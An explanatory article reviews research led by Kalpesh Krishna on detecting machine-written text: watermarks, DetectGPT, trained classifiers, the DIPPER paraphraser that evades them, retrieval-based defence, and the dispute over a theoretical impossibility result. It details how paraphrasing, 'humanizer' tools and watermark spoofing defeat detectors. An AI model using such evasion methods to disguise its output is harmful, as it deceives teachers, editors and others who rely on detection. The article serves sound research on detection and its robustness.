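# Kalpesh Krishna on whether machine-written text can be reliably detected

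## How detectors work, and what paraphrasing did to them in 2023

Kalpesh Krishna, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, has studied whether software can tell machine-written text from human writing. He and his co-authors argue that detectors which examine only the text fail once a second model has paraphrased it, and that watermarks (statistical patterns that a model's owner puts into its output) withstand paraphrasing better. They also argue that a company can recognise its own model's output, even reworded, by searching a database of everything the model has written.

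Krishna, Song and colleagues presented this position at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). Krishna did the work as a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, partly while a student researcher at Google. After finishing his doctorate in August 2023, he joined the Google team behind the chatbot Bard, and he now works on training its successor, Gemini. In *PostMark* (2024), his one later paper on detection, Chang, Krishna and colleagues again judged watermarks the most effective and robust detectors, and again noted that paraphrasing weakens them. Each paper has five authors, so the position is shared.

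### Three kinds of detector

A detector gives a text a score and flags it as machine-written when the score passes a threshold. Different kinds of detectors measure different things to produce that score.

Watermarks need the cooperation of whoever runs the model. The 2023 study used a design published a few months earlier in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Before the scores are converted, a hash function (a fixed recipe that turns any input into a random-looking number) is applied to the previous token, and the result determines which fraction γ of the vocabulary goes on a "green list". The program then adds a small constant to the score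 of every green token. Where several words would fit, this makes the model more likely to choose a green one. Where only one word fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack", the constant changes almost nothing. The text reads as ordinary prose, but anyone who knows the hash function can rebuild the green list at each position and count how many of the tokens are green.

A writer who knows nothing of the lists will hit a green token about a fraction γ of the time, by luck. In a text of T tokens that makes γT green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1−γ)T). The test expresses the surplus in standard deviations:

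z = (green − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

With γ = 0.25 and T = 200, an unwatermarked text should contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6. A watermarked text with 90 green tokens has z ≈ 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which in this example takes 75 green tokens. About three human texts in 100,000 should score that high. If another model rewrites the watermarked text and only 60 green tokens remain, z falls to about 1.6. About one human text in twenty would reach that score, which is too low for the detector to flag.

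Light editing is not much of a threat to the watermark in a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a simpler version of the scheme, where half the vocabulary is green and the model may use only green tokens. They calculated that an adversary who knew the lists and changed 200 tokens out of 1,000 in the most damaging way would still leave z at about 6.3. A paraphraser that recasts every sentence is a greater threat, because each replacement token is green only at the chance rate, and changing a token also changes the green list for the next one. The watermark is also weak in highly predictable text, where the model has few choices of token that could carry it.

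Statistical outlier tests do without any mark and look for habits that models have anyway. The best known in 2023 was DetectGPT, by Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*. Its premise is that a model tends to produce passages which it rates as more probable than close variants of the same passage. Human writers, who do not choose their words by the model's probabilities, show no such tendency. To test a passage x, the program masks a small share of the words and has a second model fill the gaps, and it does this many times over to obtain a crowd of slightly altered copies x̃. It then computes

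d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

where p is the probability that the suspected model assigns. If d is large, the passage sits on a small peak of probability, and the model probably wrote it. The trouble with paraphrase is easy to see from the formula. A paraphrase is itself an altered copy, so it has already come down from the peak. Krishna and colleagues put GPTZero, a commercial tool whose code is closed, in the same family.

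Trained classifiers learn from examples to tell human writing from machine writing. OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on pairs of texts on the same topic, one written by a person and the other by one of 34 models. In *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (January 31, 2023), OpenAI reported that the classifier caught 26% of the machine-written texts in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. It also warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. OpenAI withdrew the tool on July 20 that year, citing its low accuracy.

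### Why the false positive rate comes first

Two numbers describe a detector at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that it flags. A looser threshold raises both. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mitchell and colleagues reported a near-perfect AUROC of 0.99 for DetectGPT on text that GPT-2 generated in the style of Wikipedia paragraphs.

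Krishna and colleagues argued against using AUROC to evaluate detectors. Anyone who acts on a detector's output uses a single threshold, and only thresholds that spare nearly all human writers are tolerable. AUROC also counts performance at thresholds that nobody could defend using. A hypothetical detector that ranks every machine text above 90% of human texts and below the other 10% would have an AUROC of 0.9. But at any threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of human texts, it would detect no machine text, because every machine text would score below the threshold.

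So the study set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the human texts, and reported how much machine-written text it caught there. DetectGPT caught 70.3% of GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia passages. The comparison with the 0.99 is rough because that figure came from different texts, but a gap like this is typical when the same method is scored on both measures. The authors thought that even 1% was probably too high for real use. At that rate, a university that checks 10,000 honestly written essays will wrongly flag about 100 of them.

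### DIPPER

To attack the detectors, the authors needed a good paraphraser for long texts, but they found none. Almost all of the systems in the 25 paraphrasing papers they surveyed, from 2018 to 2022, reworded one sentence at a time, and none used the text surrounding the passage it was rewriting. So the authors built their own, an 11-billion-parameter model called DIPPER, short for "discourse paraphraser".

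Its training data came from novels. Foreign novels often have several English translations, and an existing collection matched these paragraph by paragraph. Two translators of the same French paragraph write different English with roughly the same content, so their versions are professional paraphrases of each other. The team paired up the sentences within each paragraph, shuffled their order in one version, and measured how much the two versions differed in vocabulary and arrangement. The final dataset held 6.3 million pairs. The team then trained T5, an openly available Google model, to produce one version from the other, also giving it those two measurements and the neighbouring sentences.

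Because the input included these measurements, a user can later ask for more or less change of either sort. The input also included the neighbouring sentences, so DIPPER can make changes that a sentence-level system cannot, such as replacing "he" with a name from earlier in the passage. To test how much this context helped, the authors trained a second version without it. They then used GPT-3.5 to measure how predictable each version's output was in its setting, which is a rough proxy for fluency. The version with context scored better between 58% and 71% of the time, and its advantage was largest on the heaviest rewrites.

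### What the attack did

The study tested the attack on text from three models: GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), OPT-13B (13 billion), and a version of GPT-3.5 (175 billion). Each model continued two-sentence openings from Wikipedia and answered "how" and "why" questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. There were about 3,000 prompts for each task, and each generated text was 300 tokens long. Human continuations and answers to the same prompts set the 1% threshold. DIPPER paraphrased each text only once, even if a detector still caught it.

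The fifth detector was RankGen, tested alongside the watermark, DetectGPT, GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier. Krishna and others had built it in 2022 to judge how well a passage continues a prompt, and the authors guessed that it might also work as a detector. The table gives detection rates (%) on the Wikipedia task before and after the strongest paraphrase, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
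|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100.0 → 57.2 | 99.9 → 52.8 | not tested |
| DetectGPT | 70.3 → 4.6 | 14.3 → 0.3 | 2.0 → 0.0 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6 → 14.8 | 11.3 → 10.0 | 30.0 → 15.6 |
| GPTZero | 13.9 → 1.2 | 8.7 → 1.0 | 7.1 → 1.8 |
| RankGen | 13.5 → 28.5 | 3.2 → 13.5 | 1.2 → 7.3 |

Even before paraphrasing, no detector except the watermark caught a third of the text from the two larger models on this task. GPTZero never reached 15%. DetectGPT caught 70.3% of the smallest model's text but only 2% of the text from the largest, GPT-3.5, which left almost no detections for paraphrasing to reduce. The authors therefore raised its false positive rate to 20% for that model. At that setting it caught 26.5% of GPT-3.5's texts before paraphrasing and 4.5% after, so it flagged human texts more than four times as often as paraphrased machine texts. The authors recommended against using the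 weaker detectors at all, and these figures support that recommendation.

The watermark held up best under paraphrasing. On the question-answering task, its detection rate for GPT2-XL fell from 100% to 55.8%, almost the same drop as on Wikipedia text. About half the paraphrased texts were still detected at 300 tokens. Longer texts leave more tokens to count, which became the main point of the watermark designers' reply. Light rewriting hurt DetectGPT far more. On GPT2-XL's Wikipedia text, DIPPER's lightest paraphrase lowered detection from 100% to 97.1% for the watermark, but from 70.3% to 28.7% for DetectGPT. This is roughly what one would expect, because the watermark detector counts tokens over the whole text and loses strength gradually as words change, whereas DetectGPT relies on a peak of probability that is lost as soon as the text moves off it.

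Mitchell and colleagues had run a milder test, in which a model replaced random stretches of the machine-written text. DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of the text replaced. The two results need not conflict, because an AUROC of 0.8 is compatible with catching very little machine-written text at a 1% false positive rate, and replacing isolated stretches leaves the rest of the wording unchanged.

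RankGen, by contrast, flagged paraphrases more often than originals. The authors attribute this to paraphrases fitting the prompt slightly less well than the originals, since RankGen treats a poor fit as a sign of machine-written text. Its detection rates were still too low to be useful.

Krishna and colleagues slightly overstated the general fall in detection when they named RankGen as the only exception. Paraphrasing also had almost no effect on how often OpenAI's classifier caught GPT-3.5's answers to questions. It caught 40.5% before paraphrasing, 38.1% after the strongest paraphrase, and 43.1% after lighter ones.

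Krishna and his coauthors also raised an objection of principle themselves. A watermark and DetectGPT both test whether one particular model wrote a text. After DIPPER has rewritten the text, the words on the page are no longer that model's, so a detector that doesn't flag it has arguably given the right answer. They replied that people who want a detector, such as teachers and editors, want to know whether an essay began as machine output, whichever program last changed it. A detector that any rewording can defeat fails to meet that need.

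### Whether the meaning survived

Evading a detector by garbling the text proves little, so Krishna and his co-authors checked whether DIPPER's paraphrases kept the original meaning. They first used an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, on which pairs of human translations of the same paragraph averaged 0.76 and random pairs of paragraphs from the same book averaged 0.09. They counted a paraphrase as faithful if it scored above 0.76. Between 88% and nearly 100% of DIPPER's paraphrases did so, depending on the model, the task and the strength of the rewriting. For the strongest paraphrases of GPT2-XL's Wikipedia text, the figure was 94.3%.

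This kind of similarity score can miss a changed fact, so they also hired three English teachers and editors to rate 60 pairs of original and paraphrase on a five-point scale. A 5 meant that the paraphrase preserved the meaning, and a 4 allowed for minor factual differences. The raters gave a 4 or a 5 in 81% of cases. All three agreed on the exact score for only 28% of the pairs, though most disagreements were by a single point. In their comments, the raters pointed out errors that matter. One original described how the stairway of the Great Pyramid of Cholula was moved and later put back, but DIPPER's paraphrase said this had happened to the whole pyramid. Another paraphrase gave the video-game character Sonic abilities that the original did not mention.

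The 81% is also an average over three levels of paraphrasing. The share of ratings that were 4 or 5 fell from 95% for the lightest paraphrases to 78% for the middle level and 70% for the heaviest level in the human test. The headline results came from the strongest attack, which also reordered content, and the raters never saw reordered text. So there are no human ratings for the paraphrases that brought the watermark down to 57.2% and DetectGPT down to 4.6%.

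How much this matters depends on the detector. The case against DetectGPT still holds, because even the lightest paraphrases, which the raters almost always approved, cut its detection rate by more than half. The case against the watermark is weaker. Watermark detection still caught 97.1% of the texts at the paraphrasing level where 95% of ratings were good, and 68.9% at the heaviest level the raters saw. To evade it regularly, the rewriting had to be heavy enough to start damaging the content, at least with the 2023 paraphraser.

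### How far the figures still hold

These results date from 2023, and the models were not new even then, since GPT2-XL came out in 2019. The low detection rates on unaltered text are now out of date, as three of Krishna's co-authors (Karpinska, Wieting and Iyyer) helped to show. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested current chatbots and trained detectors on some 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only the text and a plain request to judge it, caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a commercial classifier, did equally well. The 2023 remark that detectors other than watermarks are generally ineffective no longer holds for unaltered text.

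Rewriting still causes trouble for detectors, though the trouble has become more complicated. *DetectGPT* has faster successors, and *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites tests in which two recent outlier detectors caught 91–94% of directly generated text at a 1% false positive rate, but only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten. Those rewriting tests differ from DIPPER's because a person wrote the original text. Among trained classifiers, *ARB* (2026) cites a loss of 12 to 13 points of accuracy when someone translates, summarises or paraphrases machine text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports the lowest detection rate. The commercial detectors it tested flagged fewer than 4% of machine-rewritten abstracts after treatment by "humanizers", tools sold to disguise machine text.

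Paraphrasing can also make human writing look machine-written to a detector. In the tests in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), detectors with thresholds set for 1% false positives flagged up to 20% of human texts after a program had paraphrased them. Krishna and his co-authors paraphrased only the machine-written texts, so their 1% false positive rate applies only to human text that hasn't been paraphrased. It doesn't cover a student who writes an essay and then uses software to smooth the English.

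## The retrieval defence and the dispute over impossibility

To defend against paraphrasing, Krishna and colleagues proposed that providers search their stored outputs for a close match to a suspicious text. They called the method retrieval, the usual term in computer science for finding the best match in a large collection.

### Looking the text up

The provider first converts each stored output yᵢ into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the content, so that similar texts get similar lists. When someone submits a candidate text y′, the program converts that too and compares it with every entry:

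score = maximum over i of (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

The fraction measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, and it reaches 1 when they match. The detector flags the candidate if the closest entry's score exceeds a threshold. Unaltered output always scores 1, but a paraphrase scores lower, so the provider has to set the threshold below 1. The lower the threshold, the more human texts will exceed it because they happen to resemble something in the store.

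The authors tried two kinds of search. One used the automatic measure of meaning they had used to check DIPPER's paraphrases. Those paraphrases had already scored well on it, which gave this search an advantage. The other used BM25, a search-engine formula from the 1990s that looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. After BM25 picked the best match, the program scored the candidate by how many words it shared with that match.

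When BM25 searched a store of 3,000 answers from the model under test, it detected 97.8% of the strongest paraphrases of GPT2-XL's answers, 97.3% of OPT-13B's and 96.2% of GPT-3.5's, at a 1% false positive rate. Watermarking detected little more than half of the same paraphrases for GPT2-XL and OPT-13B. The authors then pooled all three models' answers, so that a human answer could resemble any of three machine answers to the same question. The detection rates fell only slightly, to between 94% and 96%. Adding about 43,000 chatbot responses that users had shared online to the original store changed the rates even less.

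BM25 did better than the measure of meaning throughout. In the pooled store, it found 95.2% of the GPT2-XL paraphrases, against 75.4%. This slightly weakens the authors' explanation that retrieval works because a paraphrase keeps the meaning. A paraphrase also keeps most names and technical terms, which help BM25 find a match because it gives more weight to rare words. Much of the success in these tests probably came from words that DIPPER had not changed.

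### Larger stores and other limits

A real chatbot produces far more than a few thousand texts, and the authors called these comparisons "more of a toy experiment". For a harder test, they used two collections of 15 million passages each, written by a version of Google's T5. One was in the style of the books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and the other was in the style of Wikipedia. They paraphrased 2,000 of the passages and searched for the originals.

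| Machine text in the style of | 1 million entries | 15 million entries |
|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg books | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Wikipedia | 90.0% | 80.4% |

A larger store makes it more likely that a human text will closely match something in it. To hold false positives at 1%, the provider must raise the threshold, and some paraphrases then fall below it. The authors described the loss as quite small and cited the Gutenberg figure. The loss was larger on Wikipedia text, and encyclopedic prose is arguably closer to a school essay than a novel is. By their conservative estimate, a service that answers five million queries a day would hold almost two billion texts after a year. If detection of Wikipedia-style text kept falling by about 2.5 points with each doubling of the store, as it did between one and 15 million texts, the rate at two billion would be about 63%. That is a crude extrapolation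 from two store sizes, but only a large provider could easily measure the actual rate. The authors estimated that collecting a billion ChatGPT responses would cost about $1 million, and they ran no test on that scale.

They gave several reasons for optimism. Long texts on the same subject soon diverge, better search methods than BM25 exist, and a teacher could restrict the search to the weeks in which students were writing the essay. The last suggestion seems the most useful, because searching less text removes most of the accidental matches. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since they put ChatGPT's output in 2023 at about five terabytes a month, roughly what a portable hard disk holds. They estimated that searching a month of it would take 130 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor.

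The length of the text matters more. In a store of two million texts, BM25 found fewer than 25% of paraphrases when the query was 20 tokens long. The rate rose quickly with longer queries and began to level off at about 50 tokens, so the method suits essays and articles better than short replies.

The authors admitted other limits that better searching will not remove. A provider can recognise only its own model's output, so if someone runs an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) on a private machine, the text will not be in any provider's store. Language models also reproduce some human texts from memory, such as the Gettysburg Address, and once a chatbot has recited the speech, the detector will attribute Lincoln's words to the machine. The authors suggested searching the training data as well, since a passage found in both the training data and the store is probably memorised.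 The provider also has no formula like the watermark's z-score for predicting how many human texts a given threshold will flag, so it has to measure that on its own data.

### The theorem

Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and four co-authors had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in the same month, March 2023. In the first version of *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), they reported that a light paraphraser could break a range of detectors. They also argued, in a "theoretical impossibility result", that even the best possible detector would do only marginally better than chance against a sufficiently good language model.

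The result rests on total variation distance (TV), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, one distribution gives the probability that a human would write each possible text, and the other gives the probability that the model would. Each distribution assigns a total probability to any set of texts, and TV is the largest difference between the two totals across all possible sets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

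A detector at a given threshold amounts to such a set, namely the texts it flags. Its detection rate is the probability that a machine text falls in the set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a human text does. By the definition of TV, the gap between them can't exceed TV:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

AUROC is the average detection rate as the false positive rate runs from 0 to 1. Averaging the right-hand side, and remembering that no detection rate can exceed 1, gives the theorem:

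AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. If TV is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, which may seem high. The first inequality is more useful to anyone who has to act on a result. At a 1% false positive rate, a TV of 0.5 allows a detection rate of at most 51%, and a TV of 0.2 allows at most 21%.

The derivation is short and correct, but it doesn't establish that TV is small or that it will shrink. For that, Sadasivan and his co-authors also had to assume that as language models improve, their text comes to resemble human text so closely that TV approaches zero. This forecast could fail even if models keep getting better, because developers train chatbots to be helpful and clear, and a model can become very good at that while keeping a distinctive style.

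The first inequality makes the forecast testable, because a detector's results put a lower bound on TV. For example, if a detector caught 97% of a chatbot's unaltered texts at a 1% false positive rate, TV between those texts and human writing would be at least 0.96. That bound would hold only for the chatbot's usual style. A user who asks for another style, or passes the text through a paraphraser, changes the machine's distribution and may bring it closer to the human one.

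The claim became more modest. When Sadasivan et al. published *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* in a journal in 2025, they dropped the word "impossibility" from the abstract. They offered "a theoretical framework" connecting AUROC to TV, with insights into the "fundamental challenges" of detection as models advance. They also wrote of detectors' "varying sensitivities" to attack, where the first version had said that paraphrasing could break them. The relation between AUROC and TV remains, but the newer wording fits it better because the theorem gives a limit for each value of TV without establishing the true value.

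### Whether retrieval contradicts it

Krishna and colleagues claimed that retrieval "directly contradicts" the impossibility result. They reasoned that the quality of the text does not affect a detector that only searches a store, so the proof does not apply. Saying that the proof does not apply is different from saying that retrieval contradicts the result, and it is much closer to the truth.

Suppose a model imitates human writing perfectly, so that the total variation distance (TV) between the two is zero. A detector that sees only the text can then do no better than guess. But if the provider has stored all 15 million passages the model has written, a simple lookup can still catch every unaltered copy. It will flag almost no human writing, because the chance that a person will independently write the same 300 tokens as one of those passages is negligible.

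This does not contradict any theorem, because the relevant comparison has changed. Once the store exists, the provider is looking for those 15 million passages and their paraphrases, so the distribution over them is the one to compare with human writing. Its TV from human writing is close to 1, and the inequality therefore permits near-perfect detection. The inference from "the model writes like a person" to "nobody can tell which texts it wrote" holds only for a detector with no record of what the model wrote.

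The same reasoning implies that retrieval also has a limit. To catch paraphrases, the detector has to flag everything within some distance of a stored text. As the store grows, the flagged range covers more of what people write about popular subjects, and the two distributions begin to overlap again. The Wikipedia results may be an early sign of this. Krishna and his co-authors were right that the quality of the prose doesn't affect the search, but how much text there is on a subject does.

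A watermark key gives a similar advantage. Sadasivan et al. concede that the ceiling on AUROC can be close to 1 for a watermarked model, because the watermark moves the model's text away from human text. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) therefore states the theorem as a limit on "post-hoc" detectors, which work without any preparation by the provider, and classes watermarks and retrieval separately as "prepared" methods. But watermarks carry a risk that a plain outlier test lacks. Sadasivan et al. also inferred enough of a watermark's hidden pattern from outside to make the detector flag human-written text, an attack called spoofing.

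Sadasivan and his co-authors had a second inequality for watermarked text that someone has paraphrased. As Ghosal and colleagues state it, the share of paraphrases that the watermark detector flags can exceed its false positive rate by at most the TV between the paraphrases and human writing. If a paraphraser wrote exactly as people do, the watermark would be useless. This inequality is also correct, and applying it also requires measuring the TV. After DIPPER's strongest rewriting, the watermark detector still flagged 57.2% of GPT2-XL's Wikipedia texts at a 1% false positive rate, so the TV between those paraphrases and human text must have been at least 0.56. Enough green tokens had survived to distinguish the two.

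### More text from the same source

Another reply to the impossibility result relies only on giving the detector more text. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the theorem concerns a decision about a single sample. Someone who wants to know whether a program runs a social media account can collect hundreds of the account's posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, small differences between machine and human text add up. The total variation distance between n machine posts and n human posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, provided that the two distributions differ at all.

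They also estimated how many samples this takes. If the TV for a single sample is δ, then reaching an AUROC of ε requires a number of samples on the order of

n ≈ (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

For δ = 0.1 and a target of 0.9, this comes to about 230 samples, up to a constant factor. Halving δ to 0.05 raises it to about 920. A platform can collect that many posts from a busy account, but a teacher with one essay doesn't have that many samples.

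Krishna and colleagues wrongly cited Chakraborty and colleagues' work as showing that the proof by Sadasivan and his co-authors was invalid in practical settings. Chakraborty and colleagues use the same inequality but apply it to a collection of texts instead of a single one. The two results are compatible, and the practical disagreement is about how much text an investigator will usually have.

A long document might replace many short ones if each sentence counts as a sample, but the sentences of an essay are far from independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to text divided into topics, where sentences within a topic depend on one another with strength ρ, from 0 to 1. This dependence adds terms to the number of samples required, the main one being 1/δ times the sum, over all topics, of ρ × (number of sentences in the topic − 1).

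That sum grows with the document. Each extra sentence on an existing topic supplies one more sample but raises the number required by about ρ/δ, up to a constant factor. When ρ is larger than δ, the number required can grow faster than the text. The authors concluded that detection is possible for any δ above zero, but their formula supports this much better for new topics or separate documents than for more text on the same topic.

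Their experiments show that detection improves with length. OpenAI's older open-source detectors improved from an AUROC of around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the passages grew longer. A simple classifier scored 0.97 when given two texts from the same source, compared with 0.73 when given one. A sentence-level paraphraser reduced performance by about 15%, but detection still worked better on longer passages.

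Using 500 human and 500 machine passages from each source, they also estimated that the best possible detector's AUROC would rise from 0.58 to 0.97 when they compared six-word sequences instead of single words. This estimate deserves less weight because few six-word sequences occur twice in so small a sample, and two batches of human writing would probably have looked almost as distinct. All these results are AUROCs, so they don't show how much machine text the detectors would have caught at a 1% false positive rate.

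### Paraphrasing again and again

Krishna and his co-authors tested retrieval against a single round of paraphrasing. Sadasivan et al. paraphrased each output repeatedly, using each new version as the input for the next round. On passages of about 300 tokens, the retrieval detector's accuracy fell below about 60% after five rounds. This fits the earlier evidence that retrieval relies heavily on the original words that survive paraphrasing, since each round can remove more of them.

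Krishna and his co-authors had considered repeated paraphrasing but set it aside because they said it leads to "excessive semantic drift", in which the text gradually loses its original meaning. If so, the attack defeats the detector but is of little use to someone who wanted the original content. Sadasivan et al. asked human raters how well the paraphrases preserved the content. According to the paper's tables, 70.4% of the paraphrases from all five rounds combined received high marks (the introduction gives 77%). In the fifth round, 61.4% did.

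These ratings partly support the objection. Nearly four in ten of the fifth-round texts failed to earn a high mark for content, which is hard to reconcile with the journal abstract's description of the damage as slight "in many cases". But most did earn one, so "excessive" is too strong overall. The fifth-round results are also not dramatically worse than those for a single heavy pass through DIPPER, which Krishna's raters scored well 70% of the time, though the comparison is loose because the two groups of raters judged different texts.

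Settling the matter requires knowing what share of texts both escape the detector and keep their content. If 40% of the fifth-round texts escaped and 61.4% kept their content, the share that did both could be anything from about 1% to 40%. It would be near the bottom of that range if the texts that escaped were mostly the ones whose meaning had drifted, as Krishna's objection implies.

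## Whether watermarks survive rewriting, and DIPPER as a later test

DIPPER's strongest rewriting left the green-list watermark detectable in a little over half of the 300-token texts. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), the watermark's designers, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, agreed that paraphrasing weakens the watermark but disputed that this makes it unreliable. They argued that some of the signal survives because a rewriter nearly always keeps some phrases and long words from the original. In their view, the important question is how much text the detector needs.

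### How much text is enough

Suppose that after paraphrasing, green tokens are still over-represented by a fraction ε. A text of T tokens then contains γT(1+ε) of them, where chance would give γT. Putting this into the z-score gives

z = εγT / √(γ(1−γ)T) = ε√(γT/(1−γ))

and solving for T gives the length at which the average text reaches a chosen z:

T = z²(1−γ) / (ε²γ)

With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of z = 4, the detector needs 48/ε² tokens. That is 192 tokens if green tokens are 50% over-represented, and 4,800 if they are 10% over-represented. The rewritten text in the earlier example has 60 green tokens where chance would give 50, a surplus of 20%. At that rate the detector would need 1,200 tokens, but the text has only 200.

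At these lengths, the average text just reaches the threshold, so about half of the texts would still fall short. Catching 95% of texts with a 50% surplus takes about 410 tokens, roughly double the 192.

The argument resembles Chakraborty and colleagues' case for collecting many posts from one account, but it applies better to a single document. A token's colour depends on a hash, so each new phrase is close to an independent random draw, even in an essay on one topic. Repeated phrases are the exception, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that counting them more than once produced more false positives than the formula predicts.

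### Rewriting by machine and by hand

To test the argument, Kirchenbauer and colleagues watermarked the output of LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter open model from Meta, and had either GPT-3.5 or DIPPER rewrite it. AUROC was above 0.999 on the unaltered text. After rewriting, it stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. The 600-token figure needs some care because both programs shorten what they rewrite. DIPPER cut 600-token texts to about 500 tokens on average, and GPT-3.5 cut them to about 300. The scores at 600 tokens therefore come from the minority of rewrites that stayed long, which may also have stayed closer to the original wording.

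An AUROC of 0.9 can't be compared directly with Krishna's detection rate of 57.2%, because the two are on different scales. If the scores of human and machine texts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 would correspond to catching about 20% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, and 0.9 to about 30%. Krishna's 57.2% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.96. Real scores don't fit these curves exactly, but the headline numbers in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' reply are clearly no more favourable to watermarks than Krishna's. The two studies also used different models and text lengths, and DIPPER ran at a moderate strength in the reply but at the strongest setting for Krishna's 57.2%.

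The formula predicts that Krishna's result would improve with length. A detection rate of 57.2% at a 1% false positive rate implies an average z of about 2.5. Since z grows with the square root of T, if the surplus of green tokens held steady, texts of 600 tokens would have an average z of about 3.5, and the detector would catch nearly nine in ten of them.

People were better at removing the watermark than either program. The team recruited 14 graduate students, told them that the text carried a watermark, and offered $100 gift cards to the three who removed it best while keeping the meaning and length. On average, the detector could still identify the watermark in their rewrites after about 800 tokens, or 500 words, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Two writers barely disturbed the watermark, and about 250 tokens were enough to detect it. One strong paraphraser hadn't submitted enough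 text for the watermark to be detected.

But the conditions favoured the detector. The watermark was stronger than in the machine tests, and the team chose passages in which it was especially prominent. The 800 tokens also came from joining several passages by the same writer. Each original answer was meant to be only 200 or 300 words long, so a teacher with one rewritten answer would usually have too little text for the detector.

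### Fragments pasted into other writing

People often keep a paragraph of machine text and write the rest themselves. If a 1,000-token document contains 100 consecutive watermarked tokens, 45 of them green, and γ = 0.25, the whole document has about 270 green tokens, compared with the 250 expected by chance, and z is only 1.5. The 100 tokens alone have z = 4.6. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore wrote a detector that searches for the stretch of text with the highest z. This search also raises the scores of human texts, so they had to reset the threshold using human writing.

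This windowed detector did best in the hardest tests, where only a tenth of the document was watermarked. The evidence is less clear when more of the document is watermarked. For a 600-token document that is one-quarter watermarked, the authors report an AUROC above 0.95 in their introduction but below 0.85 in their results.

Retrieval equalled or beat the watermark on text that DIPPER or GPT-3.5 had paraphrased, as Krishna and colleagues had claimed it would, but it did worse than the watermark on fragments pasted into other text. The retrieval program compared the whole document with each stored output, so the more text surrounded a fragment, the less the document resembled the output the fragment came from. In the retrieval test, the surrounding text was another machine answer to the same prompt, which the authors thought probably made the test too easy.

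A provider could instead search with one short stretch of the document at a time. Given BM25's results with short queries, a single pasted fragment of 100 tokens would be long enough, but the three 33-token fragments also tested would probably be too short.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also answered Sadasivan et al. directly. They argued that detectors without a watermark fail because nobody has a usable description of how machine and human text differ, even where the difference is large. Their example was a model whose random choices are fixed in advance, so that each prompt has exactly one possible output. Its total variation distance from human writing is close to the maximum, but someone who doesn't know those outputs can't recognise them. A watermark may change the text only slightly, but its owner knows exactly what changed. This is a good point, because the theorem doesn't cover how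 to build a detector, even when the distance is large enough to allow a good one.

### DIPPER as a standard attack

Krishna and his co-authors released DIPPER publicly, and watermark designers now routinely test against it. Earlier tests often replaced random words, which produces text that nobody would submit. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) used both attacks and found that the detector's p-values (the probability that unmarked text would score as high) varied about four times as much after DIPPER as after random replacement of 30% of tokens. An average detection rate can therefore hide the difference between texts whose watermark DIPPER barely weakened and texts where it removed nearly all of the signal.

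Rastogi and Pruthi (2024), in *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks*, used DIPPER on two watermarks designed to resist paraphrasing. One, called Unigram, keeps the same green list at every position, so changing a word does not change the list for the next one. The other, SIR, derives its list from the meaning of the preceding text. They generated 500 continuations of Wikipedia articles, each 200 tokens long, and set a 1% false positive rate. Unigram's detection rate fell from 99.3% to 88.7% after a light paraphrase and to 62.8% after a heavier one. SIR's fell from 93.3% to 45.5% and 24.0%, so basing the list on meaning did not by itself provide much protection.

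*BiMark* (2025), which introduces another watermark, has the most informative results on length. It also tests SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in Gemini, which draws several candidate tokens from the model and chooses among them with a keyed tournament. The table gives detection scores out of 100, not AUROCs, before and after DIPPER reworded and reordered the text at a light setting.

| Watermark | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 300 tokens |
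|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 68.9 → 13.1 | 92.5 → 27.4 | 98.1 → 49.4 | 99.8 → 66.5 |
| SynthID-Text | 97.3 → 50.0 | 98.0 → 76.1 | 99.5 → 94.8 | 100 → 97.2 |
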